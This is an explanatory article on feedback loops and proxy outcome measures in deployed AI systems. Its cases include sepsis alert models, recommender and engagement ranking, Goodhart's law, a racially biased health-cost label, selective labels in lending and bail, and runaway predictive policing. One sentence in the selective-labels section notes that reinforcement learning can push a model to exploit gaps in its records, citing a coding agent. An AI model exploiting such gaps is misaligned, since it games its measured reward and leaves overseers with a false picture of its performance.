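# Feedback loops and outcome measurement in deployed AI systems

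## How is a deployed AI system coupled to its surroundings?

A deployed AI system is a model in real use, together with the software, people and rules around it. It usually changes its surroundings. A video recommender changes what people watch, a lender's risk model changes who gets a loan, and a coding agent edits files that it will later read again. Engineers and managers then use data from these changed surroundings to judge the system, correct it and train its successor, which creates a feedback loop. Whether the loop does good or harm depends heavily on what people choose to record, because the recorded number is often only a proxy, a quantity correlated with what they care about.

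### One turn of the loop

Epic, an American maker of medical-record software, supplies hospitals with a model that warns staff about patients who may develop sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early fluids and antibiotics lower the risk of death. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version of the model. Every 15 minutes, the software computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, and an alert appears when the score passes a threshold set by the hospital. The clinician may order a blood culture, start antibiotics or do nothing. The patient gets better or worse, staff enter new measurements and orders, and the software computes the next score from a record that includes them.

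In symbols, let s be the state: the condition of the surroundings, as far as it affects what can happen next. Here that means the patient's body, but also the drugs already in it and the staff on duty. The system observes part of s (the medical record) and takes an action a, which is to alert or to stay silent. The next state s' is then a draw from a probability distribution:

s' ~ P(s' | s, a)

The right-hand side is the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. P assigns zero probability to transitions that physical facts, rules or permissions make impossible. Someone or something then records a measure m, which depends on the new state and often on the action. The operator uses these records to judge the model or to retrain it on data gathered since the last version went live.

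The dependence of m on a is easy to overlook. In the Boston-area hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, a stay counted as sepsis once staff had ordered a culture and antibiotics and a short organ-failure score had risen by at least two points. So an alert could prompt both orders for a patient whose score rose for a reason other than sepsis, and the stay would then be recorded as sepsis, making the alert look correct.

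Two measures usually summarise how well a model of this kind predicts. Discrimination, or AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a random case with the outcome gets a higher score than a random case without it; 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model assigns a 20% risk to each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should fall ill. A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Epic's score isn't a probability, so a score of 30 doesn't mean a 30% risk.

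Even a model's AUC depends on what counts as a case. Across 31,951 hospital stays, Tuttle and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.86 for a sepsis model when they used one peak score per stay, and 0.62 when they tested each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The same model's AUC fell to 0.53 when they also simulated muting the alert for eight hours after it fired, which many hospitals allow.

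Systems trained by reinforcement learning also have a reward, a number that training pushes the model to increase. For a recommender, the reward might be minutes watched.

### Why a fixed dataset hides the loop

Developers commonly test a model on stored cases by comparing its outputs with stored outcomes. Each case records a state, the action somebody took at the time, and the state that followed. The new model can propose a different action, but this doesn't affect the next state, which has already been recorded.

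The sepsis study has this limit. Epic's model ran in silent mode, computing scores that no clinician saw, so the 0.86 measures how well the scores rank patients when no alerts are sent. It doesn't measure what happens to patients after an alert, which is presumably what a hospital wants to know.

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, make the problem precise by treating the AI system and its users as coupled dynamical systems, in which the output of each is the input of the other. Their toy example is a video site with one viewer, whose attention span is a hidden state:

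next attention span = 0.5 × attention span + video quality

watch time = video quality × attention span

For example, if quality stays at 1, the attention span and watch time both settle at 2. Now suppose the site switches to cheaper videos of quality 0.5. A model fitted to the old logs, where the attention span was always 2, predicts a watch time of 1, which is correct for the first video. But the attention span then drops to 1.5, then 1.25, and continues towards 1, so watch time falls towards 0.5, half the forecast. The old logs were accurate, but they came from a period in which nothing caused the attention span to change.

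*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a practical criterion for an interactive test: the model's actions must influence later states, observations or rewards beyond a single test item. But a system can pass an interactive test without observing its surroundings, as D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, which studied agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. They recorded a frontier model's successful action sequences and had a tiny script replay them without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, a prominent benchmark, the script scored 71.1% and the model scored 70.6%. Each task began in the same state every time, so the same actions led to the same result.

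If an agent solves a task with probability p, a script built from k recorded attempts has an expected success rate of 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one attempt worked. With p = 0.5 and k = 3, that is 87.5%. When D'Oro and colleagues varied the data, the appearance and the opening screen, the script's success rate fell to 6.9%, while the model's was 45.7%. In real use, nobody resets the surroundings between tasks, so the state in which a task begins is partly the result of the system's earlier work.

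### Three speeds

The fastest feedback loop occurs within a single session, when a model reads the result of its own earlier action. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this loop by giving language models a dictionary of words and numbers and having them keep a running sum, one word per turn. They then replaced a chosen share of the model's earlier answers in the chat history with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the lower the accuracy at turn 100, even for models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at that turn when the history had no errors. Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reason at length before answering, stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

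It is less clear how far that cure extends. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier errors in a conversation can lead models to make mistakes on problems where they are initially confident. Its evidence is a low correlation between accuracy on each problem with and without the errors. This evidence looks convincing for GPT-4.1, with a correlation of 0.13 after two wrong answers, but much less so for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73). The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter adding only one per turn stays accurate where the running sum fails.

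The hospital alert can also have a fast loop. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the first version of Epic's model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.87 for all predictions up to discharge, 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for predictions made before any sign that staff had begun to act. Some of the drop may be because early predictions have less data behind them, but much of the model's apparent accuracy seems to have come from signs in the record that clinicians already suspected sepsis. Once alerts are live, this can create a loop in which an alert prompts an order, the order enters the record, and the next score rises.

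Retraining creates a slower feedback loop across versions. One version's actions shape the data engineers use to build the next, so an error may take months or years to affect a later version. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) warned from experience at Google that loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when engineers rarely update a model.

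People and institutions also adapt, on no fixed schedule. The hour-by-hour analysis of the sepsis alert found about 24 false alerts for every true one, so nurses and doctors would probably stop treating each one as urgent. A US quality measure called SEP-1 gives hospitals an incentive to treat sepsis early, which can change treatment times, and therefore the data, without any change to the model. Contact with AI can also alter people's judgement. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which interacting with AI systems amplified people's biases more than interacting with other people did. If people affected this way later label data or make decisions that a model learns from, their amplified biases can enter the next version.

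### Reinforcing and self-correcting feedback

A reinforcing loop amplifies a disturbance, and a self-correcting loop dampens it. Engineers call these "positive" and "negative" feedback, which can be confusing because positive feedback can be very harmful.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case of each. In the reinforcing loop, a model helps to ration ECMO, a costly treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. The hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. Patients like this one get no ECMO, and they die. Engineers retrain the model on the new records, and its prediction for such patients falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the improvement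 wouldn't show in the records because nobody in this group received the treatment.

Their self-correcting case is an alert for dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose, for illustration, that it assigns a 40% risk to each of 100 patients, staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and only 10 patients develop the problem. The alert worked, but it looks badly calibrated because it predicted 40 cases and only 10 occurred. Balcarcel and colleagues call this model a victim of its own success. If it were retrained without accounting for the treatment, it would learn a risk of 10% and the alert might not fire. About 40 of the next 100 patients would then develop low blood pressure, and another retraining would bring the alert back.

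In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) draw on control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. They note that negative, or self-correcting, feedback can be unstable, and that a limit such as saturation can stop a positive loop from growing indefinitely. They prefer to ask whether the whole system converges and whether the state it converges to is desirable.

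### Where a loop enters

Sculley and colleagues sorted loops by how visible they are to the engineers who run a model. In a direct loop, the model influences the selection of its own future training data. Engineers can weaken this loop by randomising some of the model's choices or by keeping part of the data free of its influence. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one model may pick the products on a shopping page while another picks the reviews, and improving either model changes which of the other's selections users click on. The two systems may belong to different companies. A bug in one investment firm's stock-market model can alter the prices that a rival's model responds to.

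This distinction does not specify what the system has changed. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 27 papers, many of them about fairness, and classified feedback loops by which part of the decision pipeline a decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | Non-native speakers get poor results from a speech recogniser and stop using it, so new training data come from native speakers |
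| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | The recorded facts used as inputs | A borrower repays a loan and their credit score rises |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who received loans |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A "risky" borrower pays a higher interest rate and so becomes likelier to default |

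Several of these loops can run at once, and lending can involve all five. Some also have a strategic version, in which people deliberately respond to the decision rule. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), which uses the same classification, notes that researchers commonly call this strategic classification. For example, a student who drills for an admissions test without becoming better prepared for college changes only a feature, the test score.

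Different types of loop have different effects, some of them beneficial. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling version, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In the feature version, the system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and new click records removed almost all of the error. This correction depended on the simulation's assumption that the new records were accurate.

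In the outcome version, the model's predictions weren't an accurate guide to users' interests, because recommending something made a click more likely and not recommending it made a click less likely. The retrained model learned to predict the clicks, but its estimates of interest drifted about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. An operator who checked predictions only against clicks would not have noticed these errors.

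## How does an outcome measure come to differ from the outcome that matters?

In that simulation, clicks were misleading because the recommender influenced them. But a measure can be wrong even before a feedback loop begins. Operators can't directly measure a patient's need for care or a viewer's satisfaction, so they have to record something else as a proxy. They make several choices in turning the outcome into a number, and each can introduce an error.

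### From a concept to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a four-level scheme from the social sciences. The first level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a word such as "demeaning". The second is an explicit definition that ties the concept to things people can observe. The third is the instruments, such as a classifier or instructions for human annotators, and the fourth is the measurements themselves. Engineers call a measurement a label when they train a model to predict it.

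Suppose a developer wants to measure how often a chatbot produces text that demeans social groups. The developer might define such text by certain patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal. People with disabilities might object that this definition leaves out calling them "inspirational". More careful counting won't fix this, because the fault is in the definition.

A well-defined measure can also be recorded badly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give an example from Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit that depends on monthly income. The software added up a claimant's wages over a one-month window that began when they applied. Someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would get less benefit as a result.

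A measure can also differ from the outcome that matters because of the label chosen. COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. But police sometimes arrest innocent people, and many crimes never lead to an arrest.

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two popular tests of stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only loosely, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as one. This makes it hard to tell what a score on either test measures.

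Errors can be random or systematic. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, links random error to a lack of reliability and systematic error to a lack of validity. The difference matters because averaging removes only random error. If someone measures a person's height many times with a decent ruler, the average approaches the true height. But men and women both exaggerate their heights on dating websites, men more so, and averaging more profiles doesn't remove the exaggeration.

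An operator can check reliability by measuring the same thing twice. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Validity is harder to check, and Jacobs and Wallach break it into seven parts.

| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
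| Face | Do the numbers look plausible? | A teacher's jump from 6 to 96 doesn't |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth, so it understates the social status of a rich artist who earns little |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
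| Discriminant | Does it track something it shouldn't? | A measure of social status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to build it? | Measured height should roughly predict weight |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already know? | People of lower social status tend to have worse health, and a measure of status should reflect this |
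| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Judging teachers by test scores encourages them to teach to the test |

Agreement between measures, known as convergent validity, can mislead when the measures share a flaw. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also count arrests, but this agreement is no evidence that any of them measures crime. The usual check in machine learning, testing how well a model predicts labels it wasn't trained on, has the same problem, because a model can predict those labels accurately even when they don't measure the outcome that matters.

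### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Cheating is one reason, but the simplest version of the effect involves no cheating.

Suppose each video on a site has some value V to viewers. The site can't observe V. It has a measure M, which also contains an error E:

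M = V + E

Assume V and E are independent, follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions and average zero. The site wants to know the average value of the videos that score m. Statisticians write this as E[V | M = m], where the E before the bracket means "expected value", not the error.

Let b = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)), where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The quantity V − bM has zero covariance with M:

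Cov(V − bM, M) = Var(V) − b(Var(V) + Var(E)) = 0

For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance implies independence. The average of V − bM is therefore zero at every score, which gives

E[V | M = m] = m · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

If value and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a video that scores 4 has an expected value of 2 and an expected error of 2. On average, half of the measured gain from picking high scorers is therefore error, no matter how many videos the site picks from. For nine-tenths of the gain to be real, the site would have to cut the error variance to a ninth of the variance in value.

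Selection still helps in this case. Suppose V and E both have a standard deviation of 1, and the site keeps the top 1% of videos by score. These videos average about 3.8 on the measure and 1.9 in value, whereas selecting on V directly would give an average value of 2.7. However, the measure is less informative among the videos the site keeps, where its correlation with value is only about 0.30, compared with 0.71 across all videos. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this a very weak version of Goodhart's law, because with normal errors the correlation falls towards zero very slowly as selection gets stricter.

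The site could find out how much of the gain was luck by measuring the chosen videos again. Their average score would drop from 3.8 to about 1.9 because the random errors would be different the second time. But this works only for random error. If the measure always scores a certain kind of video too high, the second measurement will be too high as well.

The problem is much worse when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than in a normal distribution. As a crude example, suppose the score equals the true value except for one video in 1,000, where a bug adds 10 points. If the site keeps the top 10% of videos, their average true value is about 1.7. If it keeps only the top 0.1%, nearly all of them have the bug and their average true value is about zero, so the stricter cutoff eliminates the gain.

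*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves the general result. If value and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, then the average value of cases that score above a threshold approaches the average value of all cases as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the measure can even become negatively correlated with the goal. The errors that matter are rare, so a measure can look fine to operators on thousands of ordinary cases and fail on the few extreme ones that an optimiser finds.

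The two results so far in which selection at worst wastes effort both assume that errors are independent of value, which is often false in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption. In one of its light-tailed examples, the correlation between the measure and the goal goes to zero while the expected value of the goal keeps growing, so a falling correlation isn't proof of harm. In a heavy-tailed example, pushing the measure up drives the expected value of the goal to zero.

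People who know about a target can also deliberately add to the error, E. Jacobs and Wallach note that when school districts used test-based scores to decide which teachers to keep, some schools manipulated their scores. Such manipulation adds most to E where the stakes are highest.

### Health cost as a measure of health need

The derivation treats error as luck that falls on everyone alike. In a widely used American health algorithm, it fell mainly on one group.

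US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so a commercial algorithm ranks patients by risk. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the algorithm's scores, health records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and the software prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

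The algorithm didn't use race as an input. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An operator who checked its calibration against actual costs would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes at the same score. The algorithm correctly predicted lower spending for Black patients, and so underestimated their need for care. A Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance,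 but poverty can still make it hard to get to a doctor, and Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them.

To estimate the size of the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the threshold were equally ill in both groups. Among patients who automatically qualified, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model could not make these swaps, because they rely on health data from the year being predicted.

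Their experiment on labels is more useful to someone building a model. They trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the label. One label was "avoidable" costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays. For each model, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
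|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models perform reasonably well by the usual standards. They capture similar shares of costs and illness, and a team could defend any of them as a measure of who would benefit. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last.

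Doctors had a say in who enrolled, so they could have corrected for errors in the scores, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that filled places at random among people with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of this improvement comes from how it was measured, because the new label includes health and the test also counts health conditions. The result is still impressive, because the inputs and the training process didn't change.

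The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for health. A condition has to be diagnosed before it enters the record, so people who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are. If undiagnosed illness is more common among Black patients, the true gap is larger than the measured one. The programme is meant to benefit patients, and neither cost nor illness measures that benefit. Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain most from extra help, which may not always be true.

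### Sepsis, as defined by clinicians' actions

The first version of Epic's sepsis model used a label that depended on the people the model was supposed to help, whereas the cost label recorded something that happened outside the prediction team's control.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate Epic's sepsis model, questioned two of the company's choices. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing records, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It also set the start of sepsis at the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on this label learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis. It can't learn from the cases they miss, which are presumably the ones where an alert would help most.

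In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, using a clinical definition of sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It caught only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, who hadn't received timely antibiotics. Epic and the researchers had counted different things as sepsis, and Singh, a co-author, didn't think Epic had miscalculated its results.

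Clinicians also tend to act well before a patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues found that in 84.8% of the stays with sepsis in the later Michigan study, clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met that definition. They also built a simple comparison model that ignored such orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. When they removed predictions made after the first order, this model's AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15. So more than half of Epic's fall may reflect the difficulty of early prediction.

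Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model at the same sites. When the study counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, an improvement on the old version, which had fallen to chance.

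The score still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. That threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different alert. The results also leave out 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, because those patients met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against using the score in that situation.

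The label still depends on cultures and antibiotics, as it did in the Boston-area hospitals, so it excludes untreated sepsis, which the next section discusses. Here the alerts were also live and could influence orders for both. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the switch, and found no meaningful change. This is only partly reassuring, because all four systems had already been using alerts from the old model, and any effect of alerts on the label could be present in both periods.

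Even a model that perfectly predicts when a patient will meet Sepsis-3, the definition that many models use as a label, might alert doctors too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. In the evaluation of Epic's new model, which used the same definition, the typical correct alert came only 1.9 hours before the patient met it at one health system and 4.2 hours before at another. Eight cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that some alerts counted as early come after a doctor would have wanted to start antibiotics.

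### Engagement as a measure of value to users

Social media companies have far more data but a similar problem. They rarely know whether a person is glad to have seen a post, but they know whether the person replied, shared it or lingered over it. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten such reactions. Its experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a feed that put the newest posts first.

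For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated each tweet, in random order and without being told which feed it came from. One question was whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

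Overall, people preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking to the newest ones by 0.06 standard deviations, a tiny gain for a system built to predict what people want. They liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked political tweets were also much angrier (0.75 standard deviations) and more hostile to the other side, and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents.

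Engagement was very weakly associated with better outcomes on average, but with worse outcomes for politics, where an angry reply counts as a success. A company that looked only at time on the site would have missed this, and one that asked users for a single overall rating might have missed it too.

Milli and colleagues also tested a feed based on what people said they wanted. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they selected the ten that person said they most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. What people say they want is therefore also an imperfect proxy. The test was narrow, since a real platform has many more tweets to choose from, perhaps including some civil ones from opponents.

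It is unclear whether any of this changes what people believe. Milli and colleagues measured how participants felt right after each tweet, and the feeling may fade. They cite a field experiment, published in 2023, in which Guess and colleagues tested the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on how much users disliked the other political side between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

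The two findings are compatible, because a ranking can serve people badly by showing them tweets that briefly annoy them, without changing their politics or polarising them. The field experiment also couldn't capture one important effect. If angry posts get more attention, people may learn to write more of them, which would make even a chronological feed angrier. Changing the ranking for some users won't reveal this, because the people whose posts they read are still writing for everyone else's feed.

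## What happens when the system decides which outcomes get recorded?

Twitter can log how people react to the tweets it shows them, but not how they would have reacted to the tweets it left out. Likewise, a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named such outcomes "selective labels" in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Because a person or system chose the recorded cases based on how they were likely to turn out, they aren't a random sample, and even accurate records can give a misleading picture of how well a model works.

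### Errors that leave no record

D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a student, while consulting for a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers' decisions. D’Amour could check whether borrowers repaid loans that an officer had approved but the model would have refused. When an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check because the loan was never made.

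A bad loan is recorded as a default, but wrongly refusing an applicant leaves no record of the error, so a lender can improve its default figures by refusing more people. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 820 of them would repay it. The lender's old model approves 800 of the applicants, and a stricter replacement approves only 500 of those 800.

| | Old model | Stricter model |
|---|---|---|
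| Loans made | 800 | 500 |
| Loans repaid | 720 | 475 |
| Share of loans repaid | 90% | 95% |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 100 | 345 |
| Correct decisions, out of all 1,000 | 82% | 63% |

The lender sees only the top three rows, and the repayment rate has gone up. In the first year, the lender could still notice the problem because it has old records on people like the 300 it now turns away. After a few rounds of retraining on recent loans, the training data would contain no evidence that such people repay.

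The stricter model avoids 55 defaults and loses 245 good customers, so it still pays off for the lender if a default costs more than about four and a half good customers bring in. D'Amour points out that defaults mostly hurt the lender, while wrong refusals mostly hurt the applicants. The lender therefore has little reason to look for the wrong refusals it can't see.

Differences between human decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose the most lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80. The court knows what happened to the 90. A researcher can have the model pick the 10 riskiest of them to detain, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the stricter judge released. If fewer of the model's 80 fail to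 appear in court, the model did better at the same release rate. The comparison is fair only if the judges see similar defendants, and it can't test the model on the 10 people whom even the lenient judges detained.

D'Amour also explains a newer method, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, that puts limits on the missing outcomes. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applicants to officers who follow either a strict or a lenient rulebook, and a model would approve 500 of every 1,000 applicants in each group. Of those 500, the strict officers lend to 350, of whom 330 repay and 20 default. The lenient officers lend to 380, of whom 310 repay and 70 default. Since the two groups of applicants are alike, at least 330 of the model's 500 would repay and at least 70 would default. That leaves 100 outcomes unknown, compared with 120 if the lender used only the lenient officers' records.

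The model's default rate could still be anywhere from 14%, if all 100 repaid, to 34%, if none did. To narrow the range, the lender would have to make some of the missing loans or assume something about them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two assumptions that together allow an exact answer. First, selection must depend only on the recorded facts and chance. Second, every kind of case must have some probability of selection. A judge who goes by a defendant's manner in court violates the first assumption, and nobody could tell this from the records. A lender that never lends to market traders violates the second.

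### Missing outcomes that look like good news

The same paper writes the recorded label as

Y = Z · Y*

Y* is the true outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), and Z is 1 if somebody observes that outcome and 0 otherwise. When Z is 0, the recorded label Y is also 0, even if the event happened. A lender knows whom it lent to, so it can treat the zeros for everyone else as missing data.

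A hospital often can't count the sepsis cases its staff missed. The sepsis labels in the earlier studies required staff to order a culture and antibiotics, so a patient with sepsis whom nobody suspected or treated is recorded as not having it. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and staff recognise 80 of them. The model flags 60 of those 80 and none of the other 20. It has caught 60% of the cases, but the rate calculated from the records is 75%.

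Now suppose an improved model also flags 10 of the 20 patients whom staff missed, but busy staff dismiss the alerts. In the records, the model still catches 75% of cases but has ten more false alarms. It would look worse than the old model, even though it found the patients an alert is supposed to find. Retraining on these records would train the next version not to flag such patients. Reinforcement learning can also push a model to exploit gaps in the records, as happened with a coding agent discussed later.

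Some missing outcomes can never be filled in. Doctors may end treatment for a patient with a brain injury because they don't expect recovery, and then nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcomes are certain. For the rest, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. This is better than leaving those patients out, but the experts may share the pessimism of the doctors who ended treatment.

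### Patrols and crime records

In lending and medicine, the missing records usually reflect human decisions as well as a model's. Predictive policing software shows more clearly how a model can shape its own records. PredPol, one of the first such products, came from UCLA professors in 2011. According to The Markup (2021), an American news outlet, the software recommends 500-by-500-foot squares for officers to patrol. Patrols find crimes, and the records of these crimes can influence where the software recommends the next patrol.

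Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn of coloured balls. There are two districts, A and B, and one police officer. Each red ball stands for a past incident in A and each black ball for one in B. Every day goes as follows:

1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back. The officer patrols that district.
2. The officer comes across a crime with probability λ, the district's true crime rate.
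3. If this happens, add another ball of the same colour. Otherwise, leave the urn as it is.

Suppose both districts have the same λ, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. The chance of adding a red ball is 0.6λ and the chance of adding a black one is 0.4λ. If the officer finds a crime, the expected share of red balls becomes

(60 + 0.6) / 101 = 0.6

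The expected split is the same as before, and the same calculation applies every following day. The true split is 50:50, but the data contain nothing that would correct the record.

The average share of red balls across runs is fixed, but the share in a single run can drift. Ensign and colleagues explain that the long-run share is a random draw from a Beta(60, 40) distribution, a roughly bell-shaped curve centred on 0.6. In about 95% of runs, it ends up between 0.50 and 0.69. With only 6 red and 4 black balls at the start, that range widens to 0.30–0.86, so luck in the first few weeks could determine where police go for years.

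The police could easily miss this error. If 60% of patrols go to A and 60% of recorded crimes happen there, the software's forecast looks perfect. The police would have to divide each district's recorded crimes by its number of patrols to see that a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either district.

Unequal crime rates cause a different problem. Suppose the rate is 10% in area A and 11% in area B. If patrols are evenly split, B supplies 11 of every 21 new records. Patrols then shift towards B, which raises its share of new records further. Ensign and colleagues show that eventually all patrols go to B, although it has only 52% of the crime.

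However, the urn gets there extremely slowly when the rates are this close. Ignoring chance, A's count grows in proportion to B's count raised to the power 10/11. If both districts start with equal counts, B's count has to grow about 30-billionfold before A's share falls to 10%, which is more than any city will ever record.

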